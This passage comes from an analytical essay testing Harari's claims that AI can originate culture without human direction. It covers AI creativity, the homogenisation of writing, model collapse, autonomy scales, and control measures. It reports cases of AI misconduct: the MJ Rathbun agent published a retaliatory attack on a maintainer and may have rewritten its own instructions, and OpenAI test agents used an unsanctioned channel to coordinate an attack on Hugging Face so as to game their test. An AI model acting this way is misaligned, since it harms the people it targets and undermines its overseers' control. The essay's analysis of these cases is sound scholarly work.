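Boden's distinction separates two questions that the argument treated as one: whether the finding was new to the world, and whether it was new to Claude. The enzyme was not new to the world, because biologists had already identified it in a virus. Mestre says that his group had also found the row of repeats and the accompanying protein more than a year earlier. If so, Claude's finding was new to the scientific literature but not H-creative. If Anthropic's statement is accurate and the information did not reach the model some other way, the finding was new to Claude and therefore P-creative, like the schoolgirl's theorem. If Mestre's results did reach the training data, Claude may have partly recalled the finding.

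Nobody outside Anthropic can check this, because that would require searching the training data. Anthropic's report also left out the exact prompts, which matter because, according to Zimmer, the scientists had supplied five example enzymes to start from, and choosing good examples is itself a contribution. Epoch's benchmark addresses part of this problem. Every problem on its list was open in August 2026, and no model it tested had a knowledge cutoff later than June. This rules out finished solutions in the training data, but the data could still include a mathematician's partial approach, typed into a chatbot the year before. Zimmer notes that a leading mathematician had been using OpenAI's models on a famous problem before OpenAI claimed to have solved it.

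Even honest parties with full records may find credit hard to divide. Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* describes a doctoral student at MIT and two cryptographers in the University of California system who put the same question to the same OpenAI model in different ways. They submitted their papers three hours apart. Scientists usually take such coincidences as a sign that an idea's time had come, but here both groups had used the same model. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom Willison (2026) quoted in September, warned that even a rumour of someone's research can now set off a massive AI effort on the same problem. He thought researchers might respond by keeping promising directions to themselves. Fewer new ideas would then circulate among humans, whether or not AI could produce original ones.

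Patent law avoids the difficulty by recognising only people as inventors. American guidance of November 2025 describes AI systems as "instruments used by human inventors", according to the law firm Steptoe. Steptoe also discusses a drug from the company Insilico, whose patents list only humans although AI seems to have played a substantial part in its discovery. Patents therefore can't be used to measure how much invention has passed to machines, since they credit all of it to people.

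### More good stories, less variety

AI can make individual writers' stories more original while making the stories more alike as a group. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked 293 people to each write an eight-sentence story. Some worked alone, some could request one opening idea from GPT-4, and some could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories. Those by writers with access to five ideas scored about 8 per cent higher for novelty than those by unaided writers, and 9 per cent higher for usefulness, a measure that included how publishable they seemed. The weakest writers gained the most. But the stories that drew on AI ideas were more similar to one another than those written without AI.

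Training on people's ratings seems to be part of the cause. Vishakh Padmakumar and He He found in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023) that essays became more alike when people wrote with a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned on human feedback, but not when they wrote with the untuned version. If most raters prefer a familiar answer, a model trained on their ratings will give that answer to everyone.

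Models from different companies also tend to give similar answers. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, fifty times each. Nearly all of the 1,250 answers described time as a river or, less often, as a weaver. A writer who switches from one company's chatbot to another's may therefore get less variety than she expects.

A monoculture is a field planted with a single crop, which a single disease can destroy. Shim, a biologist at California State University, Fresno, warns of a "knowledge monoculture" in which researchers who depend on the same AI systems neglect the same questions. Her article offers no measurements, but the time metaphors make the worry credible.

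The evidence is mixed. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024), Joshua Ashkinaze and colleagues showed more than 800 people earlier participants' ideas with AI ideas mixed in. People who saw many AI ideas collectively produced more varied ideas than those who saw none, though their individual ideas were no better. Sameness also depends partly on how people ask. In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Zhang and colleagues asked models for several answers with a probability for each, instead of a single answer, and got 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity in creative writing. Models can therefore produce more variety than they usually do, but most users will never ask for it.

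### Models that learn from models

Harari expected AI culture to move further from human examples each year, but one experiment suggests that it might deteriorate instead. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, used its output to train the next model, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

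When each model is trained on the previous model's output, rare expressions disappear first. If an expression occurs in one sentence out of every thousand, a model that reproduces this rate exactly still has about a 37 per cent chance (0.999 to the power of 1,000) of leaving it out of a sample of a thousand sentences. The next model, trained on that sample, then cannot reproduce it. Over many generations, common expressions crowd out the rest. Minority dialects and unpopular opinions face the same risk if they are rare in the data.

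The experiment threw away most or all of the human text after the first round, which no sensible developer would do. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept the original data and added each new batch of machine text to it. For a simple linear model they could calculate the result. When each batch replaces the one before, the error after n rounds is n times the error after the first. When the batches accumulate, the error grows only in proportion to

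1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

and this sum never exceeds about 1.65, however many rounds there are. Their experiments with language models showed the same contrast.

With a reliable test, an AI can learn even without human examples. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, learned Go from only the rules and games against itself, then won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. Its training data did not degrade, because each game ended in a win or a loss, a result the program could not make up. The proof checker Lean can provide the same kind of test for mathematics.

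Public life has few tests of that kind, but an AI system can count clicks, sales and votes, and it could learn from these without limit. The agent in the earlier example, which ran a political blog and checked its visitor figures, was already doing this on a small scale. Such a system might well find original ways to attract readers, but its ideas would not have to be true or good for anyone.

### Does the argument need originality?

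Content can also have influence without being original. In 2017 the American telecommunications regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, invited comments on its plan to repeal rules on equal treatment of internet traffic. It received more than 22 million, of which the New York attorney general later found nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had submitted millions in favour of repeal, and one college student had used software to submit 7.7 million against it. Neither side needed new ideas or a language model. The fake comments probably changed little, since the regulator went ahead with the repeal it had already proposed, but they made the consultation useless as a guide to public opinion. A language model could now word each comment differently, which would make the fakes harder to find.

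The weak version of the claim therefore doesn't depend on the outcome of the disputes about proofs and enzymes. The middle version does in part, because it requires AI to outweigh humans in both originating and selecting shared ideas. Machines could lead in origination quite soon by volume alone if every reworded paragraph counts as new content, but the evidence so far suggests they are well behind in producing new ideas, except in a few fields with strict tests. The studies of sameness support Harari's view on selection. When 25 models offer everyone the same two metaphors, they add no new ones, but they influence which existing metaphors people keep using.

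Harari's forecast of a completely new culture is the most demanding claim, because it requires AI to achieve transformation in Boden's sense, in matters where nobody can check the answer. No case yet shows AI doing this. The strong version could still come true without such transformation if people lost control to systems that only recycled existing human ideas. People would then still be the main source of ideas that change a field, which might help them recover control if others could find those ideas among everything the machines produced.

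## What counts as acting without human direction?

The third premise is that AI can originate content without human direction. The usual objection, that people built the system, switched it on and can switch it off again, is true of today's AI but doesn't show that people direct everything it produces. A newspaper owner who founded a paper, hired its editor and can shut it down whenever she likes directs the paper, but she didn't direct an editorial that she first sees in print and strongly disagrees with.

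### Seven points of direction

People can direct an AI system's content at seven points. In the earlier example of the agent that runs a blog on local politics, a developer gives the model its general habits in *training*. The blog's owner writes *standing instructions*, such as a rule to be polite about the mayor, which the program sends to the model on every pass. She also sets the *goal* of building a readership. She may choose the *particular item* by asking for an article on bus lanes, and give or refuse her *approval* after reading the draft. She can control *publication* by keeping the blog's password and posting each article by hand. She also has the *power to stop* the agent.

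The definition of autonomous content depends on whether a person chose the particular article and whether a person approved it. Training the agent and having the power to stop it apply to everything it writes, so they cannot show that anyone wanted that article.

The table applies the seven points to four cases. Truth Terminal was a chatbot with an account on X. Moltbook is a social network for AI agents. MJ Rathbun was an agent that published an attack on a programmer. The last column covers a large group of agents that OpenAI was testing in July 2026 and that exchanged messages without permission.

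| Did a person direct it? | Truth Terminal | Moltbook agents | MJ Rathbun | OpenAI's test agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Yes, partly its creator | Yes, AI companies | Yes, AI companies | Yes, OpenAI |
| Standing instructions | Unclear | Yes, owners and the platform | Yes, but the agent could edit them | Unclear |
| Goal | Loosely, to post on X | Loosely, to take part | Yes, to fix scientific software | Yes, the test tasks |
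| Particular item | Usually not | Sometimes | Probably not | No |
| Approval | Yes | Sometimes | Probably not | No |
| Publication | Yes | Owners connect the agents, which then post | Operator supplied the accounts, agent posted | No |
| Power to stop | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### A scale based on the user's role

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work, and the car industry has a well-known scale for self-driving. For AI agents, the framework adopts five levels from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay by Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They define autonomy as how far developers have designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and they name each level after the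 user's role. Their essay shows how an agent with the same model and tools would handle one request, for a report on the use of generative AI in the United States, at each level.

1. **Operator.** The user plans and does the work. The agent suggests search terms, summarises a document or completes some code when she wants it to.
2. **Collaborator.** The agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. They divide the tasks between them, and she can take over the agent's share at any time.
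3. **Consultant.** The agent leads and asks the user about her preferences. She can comment and request changes, but she cannot take over.
4. **Approver.** The agent turns to the user only when it gets stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. It picks the format of the report, for example, and asks her to confirm it.
5. **Observer.** The user can read a log of the agent's activity and press an emergency off-switch. She has no other means of involvement.

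The names can be confusing because an older scale uses some of them for the AI's role instead of the user's. On that scale, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reviews, "consultant" is a low level at which the AI does substantial work, but only when a human calls on it.

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from what an agent can do. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a program that can only do arithmetic may run for days unsupervised. To measure autonomy, they propose giving an agent a set of tasks while a user stands by, at first without helping. If the agent falls short of a chosen success rate, the user helps more in each later round, starting with simple approvals. The least help the agent needs to reach that rate determines its level. The test measures how much user involvement an agent needs,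 which can differ greatly from how much it gets, for example when a careless owner leaves a level 2 agent running alone.

The scale has another limit as a test of Harari's premise. The "user" may itself be an AI agent, since one agent can hand a task to another. A level 1 agent could then follow its operator's every command with no human involved. Even when a human approves the agent's actions, that approval may mean little. Feng and colleagues worry that bored users will rubber-stamp whatever the agent proposes, and that an agent with different aims from the user's could exploit this to get risky actions approved.

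Experts also disagree about whether any system has reached the top of the scale. *Defining AI Agents* repeats the view that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. Feng and colleagues place two research systems at level 5: Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, and The AI Scientist, which writes research papers. The disagreement is partly about what "fully autonomous" means, because a level 5 agent still has a user who made the request and can switch it off.

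### Truth Terminal and its coin

In June 2024 the researcher Andy Ayrey gave a language model its own account on X. He had made it by further training an open model, Llama 70b, on conversations with a modified version of Claude Opus, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*. The model's posts soon turned to the "goatse singularity", a mock prophecy named after an obscene picture from the early internet. By July the account was posting claims that it was sentient and that Ayrey was having an affair, according to the timeline in Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel*.

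The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, amused by the bot, sent it $50,000 in bitcoin that month. According to The Defiant's *Sentient AI Agent Funded by Marc Andreessen Adopts Its Own Memecoin*, the bot had told him it planned to launch a digital coin that only people who engaged with it could buy. It never launched one. In October an anonymous person, inspired by the bot's posts, created a coin called GOAT. Index.vn's *AI bot that posts unusual content receives $50,000 in bitcoin* says an X user then encouraged the bot to discuss the coin. It did, and traders bought the coin. *Truth Terminal* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024) put the coin's total value at $300 million on 22 October.

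Many traders believed the AI had made the coin. DL News traced this belief to a widely shared post saying that Andreessen had sent money to an AI agent "to help it escape into the wild" and that the agent had now "spawned" a cryptocurrency. Readers apparently took "spawned" to mean "created", and the coin's price doubled by the end of the day.

Horowitz and Andreessen called the bot autonomous, but its creator, Ayrey, was more careful. IBTimes' *Permissionless Funding* (2024) reports that he called the tweets "its own" but filtered the bot's responses before posting "to check for isms and infohazards". "Isms" presumably meant racism and the like, and infohazards are information that could do harm. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* adds that he admitted the system often relied on human discretion. The online encyclopedia IQ.wiki quotes Ayrey saying that he also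 managed the bot's wallet, which he planned to pass to a trust or similar legal entity.

Ayrey did not write the posts, but he approved each one, so they were not autonomous content. Truth Terminal is better evidence that machine-written text can influence people. A joke that no person had thought up contributed to a market worth hundreds of millions of dollars, at least on paper. But another person made the coin, and thousands more chose to buy it.

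### Moltbook

Moltbook removed the need for somebody like Ayrey. It opened on 28 January 2026 as a Reddit-like forum where only AI agents may post while humans watch. Within days its agents appeared to be debating their own consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism and writing manifestos against humanity. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity". Meta has since bought the site. By May it had more than 200,000 agents with verified owners and 2 million posts, according to *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026).

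Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, a free program that people install on their own computers. *Form Without Function* (2026) explains how they post. The owner installs a file of instructions from Moltbook. OpenClaw has a timer, called the heartbeat, that goes off every 30 minutes by default. Each time, even if the owner is asleep, the agent downloads more instructions from Moltbook's server and follows them, reading the latest posts and perhaps commenting or writing one of its own.

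An agent's owner and Moltbook's staff therefore both write its standing instructions. The owner describes its personality and beliefs in a file called SOUL.md, and the staff tell it what to do on the site. Agents keep downloading the staff's instructions, so the staff can change the behaviour of thousands of them at once. The staff also supplied some of the conversation by suggesting in their file that agents "share something you helped your human with today". Agents often referred to "my human", which outsiders found touching or sinister.

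#### Separating people from agents

The security firm Wiz had found that Moltbook's database was open to anyone. The database showed that about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents that Moltbook claimed, and the flaw also let people post as any agent. Some early research still treated the site's content as the agents' own work. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026), for example, states that autonomous AI agents wrote every post and comment in its data.

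Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to tell the two kinds of activity apart by their timing. Li, who works at Tsinghua University's School of Economics and Management, reasoned that an agent left to its heartbeat posts at regular intervals, while a person prompts it at odd moments. For each agent he computed the *coefficient of variation*:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

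An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. Li counted scores below 0.5 as autonomous and scores above 1 as showing human influence. He had two weeks of data, with 226,938 posts, and could classify the 9,838 agents that had posted at least five times. He classified 15.3 per cent of these as autonomous and 54.8 per cent as human-influenced. The remaining 29.9 per cent fell in between.

Li then looked for the first agent to post about each of six topics that had made headlines, and found none that was clearly autonomous. The earliest posts on consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency came from agents that posted at irregular intervals. The first anti-human manifesto came from an agent in the middle group. Such posts fell from 0.43 to 0.06 per cent of the total after a shutdown that disconnected every agent until its owner logged it in again, which Li took as a sign that people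 had been keeping the theme going. He traced the phrase "my human" to the site's instructions, but could not determine where the agents' supposed secret language came from.

Li's percentages are less reliable than they look. Suppose an agent checks the site at every heartbeat and posts at random on a fraction p of those checks. Its coefficient of variation is then √(1 − p). If it posts on one check in eight, it scores 0.94 and lands in the middle group, although no person has intervened. To count as autonomous, it would have to post on more than three-quarters of its checks. One long interruption also distorts the result. An agent that posts every four hours for a fortnight, except for two days when its owner's computer is off, scores about 1.1 and is classed as human-influenced. Li assumed a heartbeat of four hours or longer, but his own autonomous agents typically posted about eleven times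 a day, which would be hard with at most six checks a day.

Li had no posts whose origin he knew, so he used the shutdown to validate the method. He reports that irregular agents came back first, because their owners were paying attention, and made up 87.7 per cent of those posting in the first six hours. But he contradicts this elsewhere in the paper, where he says a surge of regular agents followed the restart because they needed no reconnecting and so returned before the others.

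Timing is also weak evidence of who chose the words. An owner who types "post something now" leaves the whole text to the model, and posts that an owner writes and schedules for noon would look automated. In Li's most dramatic example of human manipulation, four accounts produced 131,399 comments, about a third of the total in the first part of his data, nearly all on one day. Li concluded that a single person ran the accounts. That person can hardly have read so many comments in a day, let alone approved them, so most were probably autonomous content even though a human was behind the campaign.

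Other researchers have looked at agents' instructions rather than their timing. *When Agents Talk* (2026) concludes that Moltbook agents are not fully autonomous because their owners decide what they believe, how they communicate and which topics they take up, and it compares an agent to "a programmable persona". This is right about standing instructions, but an owner can set an agent's opinions without directing each post, much as a newspaper owner can set her paper's views without directing each article. The busiest account in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) published 6,384 posts in 15 days, or more than 400 a day. Its owner may have set its opinions in advance but probably did not read most of the posts. The study did not check that the accounts in its data belonged to machines, though no human could type at that rate for long.

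The agents' own testimony is of little help, because a language model can produce it whether or not it is accurate. When *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) asked several agents about their posts, one answered that it was its user's agent, "not an independent voice". Another said that most of what it drafted never appeared.

The case against Moltbook shows only that its most famous episodes are poor evidence of spontaneous behaviour. Li may be wrong about many individual agents, but people could post as any of them and had money and attention to gain by it. There is also no good evidence that humans wrote most of Moltbook.

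### An agent attacks a programmer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a popular free Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 an account named crabby-rathbun, which called itself MJ Rathbun, proposed a small change to make the code run faster. Shambaugh closed the proposal under a policy that requires a human contributor. The agent responded with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words, in which it accused him of prejudice and "gatekeeping". It complained that the code had been rejected "Not because it was wrong", according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*.

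Shambaugh reported in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on his blog The Shamblog, that the account had been active for 59 hours without a break and had published the attack eight hours into that stretch. No person works like that, so a program was almost certainly doing the posting. But the record could not show whether somebody had told it to retaliate.

The operator then came forward anonymously. They described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software, as The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also reported. They had told the agent to find and fix bugs and to blog often about its work, so they could follow it without receiving messages. They also switched between models from several companies so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. When the agent told them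 that somebody had commented on its code, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". After the attack drew complaints, they told it to "act more professional".

By this account, nobody had ordered the attack or read it before it went out. The operator wrote in the statement, "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the context strongly suggests that they left out a "not".

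The agent's SOUL.md file helps to explain its behaviour. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions to have strong opinions, not to "stand down", not to let humans or AI "bully or intimidate" it, and not to be an asshole. It did not mention Shambaugh or revenge. The file ended with an invitation for the agent to revise it, and the operator did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared, so the agent may have written part of its own standing instructions.

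Shambaugh put the chance that the agent acted without instruction, review or approval at 75 per cent, the chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack at 20 per cent, and the chance that a human was only pretending to be an agent at 5 per cent. These are one man's estimates, and he was the victim, but he set out the evidence on each side. The agent had published long, error-filled posts faster than a person could have researched them, and it later apologised, which a troll would have had little reason to arrange. However, the operator was anonymous, left the agent running for six days after the attack, and could have invented the whole account. To support the possibility that a human was posing as an agent, The Shamblog cites Li's study as an estimate that humans posing as bots produced 54 per cent of Moltbook's activity. Li's figure does not support this possibility because it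 was for agents with irregular timing.

If the operator told the truth, the agent kept offering them a say and they kept declining. In the terms of Feng and colleagues, the operator changed their own role from consultant to observer. This fits Feng and colleagues' view that autonomy comes more from a human decision than from an agent's abilities, except that here the operator made the decision, not the developer.

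A sequel to the affair shows how little human approval can guarantee. A reporter at the technology site Ars Technica used AI while writing about the case, and the published article contained quotations that Shambaugh had never said. The reporter put his name to the article and later took responsibility, but he had not checked the quotations, so part of it was machine-made content that no human had really chosen.

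### Messages that nobody had sanctioned

MJ Rathbun at least had permission to publish. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing set up their own channel. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents used a shared, unsanctioned "message board" to coordinate an attack lasting several days on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The three investigators, two from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's premises.

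According to FIE UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to stay isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents later took part in the attack. No person had requested or approved any of these messages or files, or authorised the place where they appeared.

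It is the clearest of the four cases because it doesn't rely on the word of an anonymous operator. The investigators did depend on OpenAI for access, and the company redacted their report, though they state that the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. Agents wrote the messages for other agents, which read them and acted on them, so the messages count as content that had effects. But they were not addressed to the public, so we can't infer from them whether such agents could write a law or a creed that people would adopt.

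The agents' purpose was still connected to their work. METR concluded that they attacked mainly to find out how the test would score them. OpenAI had set the test, and the agents tried to succeed at it by means that nobody wanted. MJ Rathbun's attack followed the same pattern, since the operator wanted the code accepted and Shambaugh was preventing that.

### What people still held

AI has already produced content without a human choosing or approving each item. No human did either for the posts on OpenAI's message board, probably none did for the attack on Shambaugh, and almost certainly none did for much of what the busiest Moltbook accounts produced. Humans lacked control over publication only in the OpenAI case. Their standing instructions usually remained in place, but an agent that is allowed to edit its own instructions can gradually loosen them.

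In every case a person or company had trained the model, given the system something to do and kept the power to stop it. The power to stop it has been the most reliable of these controls. Moltbook's operators took the whole site offline after the security breach, which cut off every agent at once. Shambaugh asked MJ Rathbun's operator to shut it down, and the account went quiet. OpenAI ran its own test agents and later paused some of its training.

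But a person can only stop activity she has noticed. MJ Rathbun kept working for six days after its attack, and OpenAI's agents continued their attack for several days. Switching off an agent also does not withdraw what it has published. People may have already copied the text, believed it or, in the case of GOAT, put money into it.

The third premise is therefore true of individual items. AI systems do publish things that no person has chosen or read, and this requires no exotic technology, only an owner who prefers not to approve each item. If the owner reads nothing, the AI chooses what to publish, and so does some of the selecting that the middle version of the claim requires. The premise has much less support as a claim about whole enterprises. Harari's company with no executive behind it would have to keep setting its own goals and paying its own bills, with nobody able to close it.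 Truth Terminal, the supposed AI millionaire, could not spend its money without Ayrey.

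## Is AI a tool or an agent?

AI systems already publish things that no person has chosen, but people still supply their goals, computers and money. Harari concludes that AI is an agent. Many social scientists and computer scientists reply that it is a tool, or at most a new technology of a familiar kind, which people make, own and can control. If they are right, any influence that seems to pass to AI may stay with the people behind it.

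### A knife that decides

According to the Digital Watch transcript, Harari said at Davos that a knife is a tool because the person holding it decides whether to cut salad or murder someone. He described AI as a knife that can make that decision by itself. In a July 2026 interview with Jiménez Barca (2026), *La IA podría ser una gran psicópata manipuladora*, he defined a tool as something fully under your control and an agent as someone who makes decisions.

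Something can be a tool even if its user doesn't fully control it. A chainsaw can kick back and a car can skid on ice, but neither is an agent. The distinction between tools and agents therefore depends on the word "decide", which can mean several things.

A thing decides, in a very weak sense, whenever it acts without a person choosing at that moment. A landmine does this when somebody steps on it. A spam filter does slightly more, because it sorts each message by its contents, including messages its programmers never imagined. Most people would still call both tools.

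A system that has a goal and changes its method when something gets in the way is harder to describe as a tool. A landmine that fails to go off doesn't try another approach. The AI agent MJ Rathbun did when it published a blog post against Scott Shambaugh after he rejected its code. Unlike someone using a knife, the person who gives such a system a goal no longer decides what it will do to reach that goal.

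Harari's example of a knife that chooses between salad and murder suggests something stronger, that AI can choose its aims as well as how to pursue them. There is little evidence that AI agents choose their own aims. MJ Rathbun and OpenAI's test agents both used harmful means to pursue aims that people had given them.

Harari also told the Davos audience that AI agents can acquire a will to survive. But an agent with any long task has a reason to avoid being switched off, because that would stop it from finishing the task. Resistance to shutdown would be dangerous, but it would not prove that the agent had a goal of its own.

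Something can be both a tool and an agent. A sheepdog chooses its own path around the flock, but the shepherd still uses it as a tool. Vortigern's mercenaries were also agents, and they became a threat because they had weapons and wanted land, and he could not make them leave. Showing that AI is an agent therefore does not show that people have lost control of it.

### Large models as a cultural technology

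The best-known case against treating AI as an agent appeared in *Science* in March 2025. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans, 2025) calls the whole debate about large models as intelligent agents "fundamentally misconceived".

The argument begins with how people cope with a world too complicated for any one person to understand. People learn from one another through language, and later inventions such as writing, print and internet search let them learn from strangers. They also coordinate through markets, bureaucracies and elections, which work partly by summarising information. A baker doesn't need to know about the harvest, the cost of diesel or the miller's rent, because the price of flour reflects all of them. An election result similarly sums up the opinions of millions of voters.

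These summaries are *lossy*, meaning they leave out information that nobody can recover from them. The baker can't tell from the price whether a drought or a strike has made flour expensive. The loss is sometimes disastrous. Before the 2008 financial crisis, central banks relied on a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where trouble was building.

Farrell and colleagues argue that large models summarize text and pictures much as prices summarize information about trade. They compare a model to a JPEG, an image file that saves space by discarding detail. The summary is unusual because people can rework it, for instance by asking for a legal argument in plain language. On this account, somebody who asks a chatbot to help with a cover letter is dealing, through a machine, with thousands of earlier job applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers.

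Unlike cultural technologies, agents such as humans and other animals perceive a changing world, act on it, revise their picture of it as evidence comes in, and set themselves new goals. Cultural technologies depend on these abilities, because without people's new ideas there would be nothing worth passing on. A larger model trained on more data would be a better summary, but Farrell and colleagues hold that it would be no closer to being an agent. They see models' false statements as a sign of this, because a model generates likely words and has no conception of truth or falsity.

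They also explain why so many people still see AI as an agent. They see chatbots as continuing a tradition of invented characters, such as Hercules and Peter Rabbit, that people have always used in stories to pass on information. People also talk about markets and states as if they were persons.

Farrell and colleagues concede that they see no reason in principle why an artificial system could not have the abilities of an agent, since human brains have them. They claim only that the systems of the time were very far from having them.

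That concession matters more now than it did in March 2025. Their argument is about models on their own, not AI agents. When an agent runs code and receives an error message, it gets information about the world that was not in its training text and that affects what it does next. Developers have also trained models on tasks that a computer can grade, which rewards success whether or not the answer resembles human writing. Farrell and colleagues may be right that scaling alone would never have produced agents, but developers did more than scale models. Of the abilities on Farrell and colleagues' list, the evidence remains weakest for setting new goals.

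#### Grain, growth figures and government offices

Farrell and Shalizi have since developed the social side of the argument. They treat AI as one more way of reducing a complicated world to a few manageable categories. For any such method, they ask which details it drops and who benefits as a result.

In nineteenth-century Chicago, traders sorted grain into a few grades so that buyers could order it without inspecting it. The owners of the grain elevators, which were large storehouses, found they could mix good grain into poor until the result only just qualified for a higher grade. Farmers felt they were being robbed, but the system looked technical and they struggled to explain how it worked against them. The elevator owners gained because of how the grades were drawn, without any machine planning to cheat the farmers.

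Farrell and Shalizi doubt that AI could simply replace a government department, because much of a department's work is choosing between goals that have no common measure. The American agency that ran public works during the Depression, for example, had to weigh stimulating the economy against giving the unemployed immediate help. A computer can search for the best way to reach one goal, but no calculation can show how much of that goal is worth giving up for another. This is a good argument that AI would not make such choices objectively, but a weaker one that AI will not make them at all, because human officials have no formula either. They choose because they have the authority to do so, and a government could give that authority to a machine.

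Officials would also adapt to AI. When China's leaders began rewarding provincial officials for economic growth, the officials found ways to improve the figures. An official whose superiors rely on AI-written reports can try to influence the documents the AI reads. Farrell and Shalizi tentatively bet that bureaucracies using AI will be less controllable than either enthusiasts or critics expect. People would still compete for power in them, as the cultural-technology view predicts, but those at the top might not get their way.

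### AI as normal technology

In April 2025 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a different case for continuity, arguing that AI is "normal technology". They use "normal" even for technologies as important as electricity and the internet, and mean that AI will change society through the same slow process and that people can and should stay in control of it. Farrell (2025), in *Understanding AI as a social technology*, contrasts their view with AI 2027, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI speeds up its own development and eventually escapes human control.

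Narayanan and Kapoor expect the process to be slow because a better method has to become a product, and then people have to reorganise their work around it. Electric power did little for factory productivity for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, until owners redesigned their factories around production lines. Air traffic control still relies on some technology from the mid-twentieth century. By August 2024 about 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor expect still more delay where errors are dangerous. Their example is a hospital program for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

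In their second argument, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish *capability*, what a system can do, from *power*, its ability to change its surroundings. They accept that capability will probably increase indefinitely, but argue that a capable system has little power until somebody gives it access to, say, a bank account or a computer network. Kokotajlo and others who fear superintelligence tend to assume that such systems will acquire power, so they focus on giving them the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop them from acquiring dangerous amounts of power.

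They describe many ways to do this. One is to have a person approve every action, but they think this works badly, because the person either starts approving everything without checking or loses business to a less careful competitor. Computer security already has a rule of *least privilege*, under which a program gets access only to what its task requires. Engineers build circuit breakers that stop a system when it passes a set limit, and they make actions reversible where they can. Auditors can test a system before release, and monitors can watch it afterwards. The owner of the blog agent described earlier could restrict it without reading everything it writes or knowing how the model works. She could limit it to three articles a day, keep the password to the site's settings, and have a simpler program hold back any article that names a private person.

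Narayanan and Kapoor also expect companies to catch the worst systems early. For example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips quickly stole them from a shop, the company would send it back to its engineers long before anyone let it run a bank.

They have since defended and refined the view. In a later guide, which Farrell quotes, they deny that their message is "nothing to see here, move along". They say that powerful technologies such as cars and social media regularly have social effects nobody predicted, because the effects depend on how people and the technology interact. They also argue that AI systems able to improve other AI systems would not lead to superintelligence, because the main obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside its technical design.

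Narayanan and Kapoor have drawn a range of published replies. AI 2027 treats AI as "profoundly abnormal", and Scott Alexander, who co-wrote it, published a response that Farrell calls grumpy. The columnist Ezra Klein worries about children who will grow up with constant access to AI, and is surprised at how quickly people have come to treat it as normal. Ethan Zuckerman, who studies media, is sympathetic but thinks "normal" wrongly implies that AI behaves as understandably as earlier technologies. The computer scientist Ben Recht rejects both "snake oil" and "normal technology" as ridiculous extremes. Farrell himself complains that Narayanan and Kapoor, as computer scientists, have few specific arguments about the social consequences.

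Applied to Harari's claim, Narayanan and Kapoor's position is weakest in its argument about speed. Technology spreads slowly where institutions, such as hospitals, have to test it before adopting it. But nobody had to test MJ Rathbun before it started a blog, and Moltbook filled with agents within months of opening. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say regulators acted too slowly on social media, partly because it is hard to trace a social harm to a product. Investigators can't examine a country's news feeds to find out why its politics turned bitter in the way they can examine a car after a crash. AI-written content has much more in common with social media than with cars.

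### Four candidates for agency

People are made of cells and are still agents, so what AI is made of doesn't settle whether it is an agent. Some philosophers look at behaviour instead, and the best-known account of this kind is in Daniel Dennett's *The Intentional Stance* (1987). Someone playing chess against a computer could in principle predict its next move by tracing every instruction in its code, but in practice it works far better to assume that the computer wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and then work out what it should do. Dennett called this the *intentional stance*. He held that a system has beliefs and desires if people can reliably predict its behaviour by assuming that it does. A lectern doesn't qualify, because people can predict from its weight alone that it will stay where it is, without assuming that it wants to.

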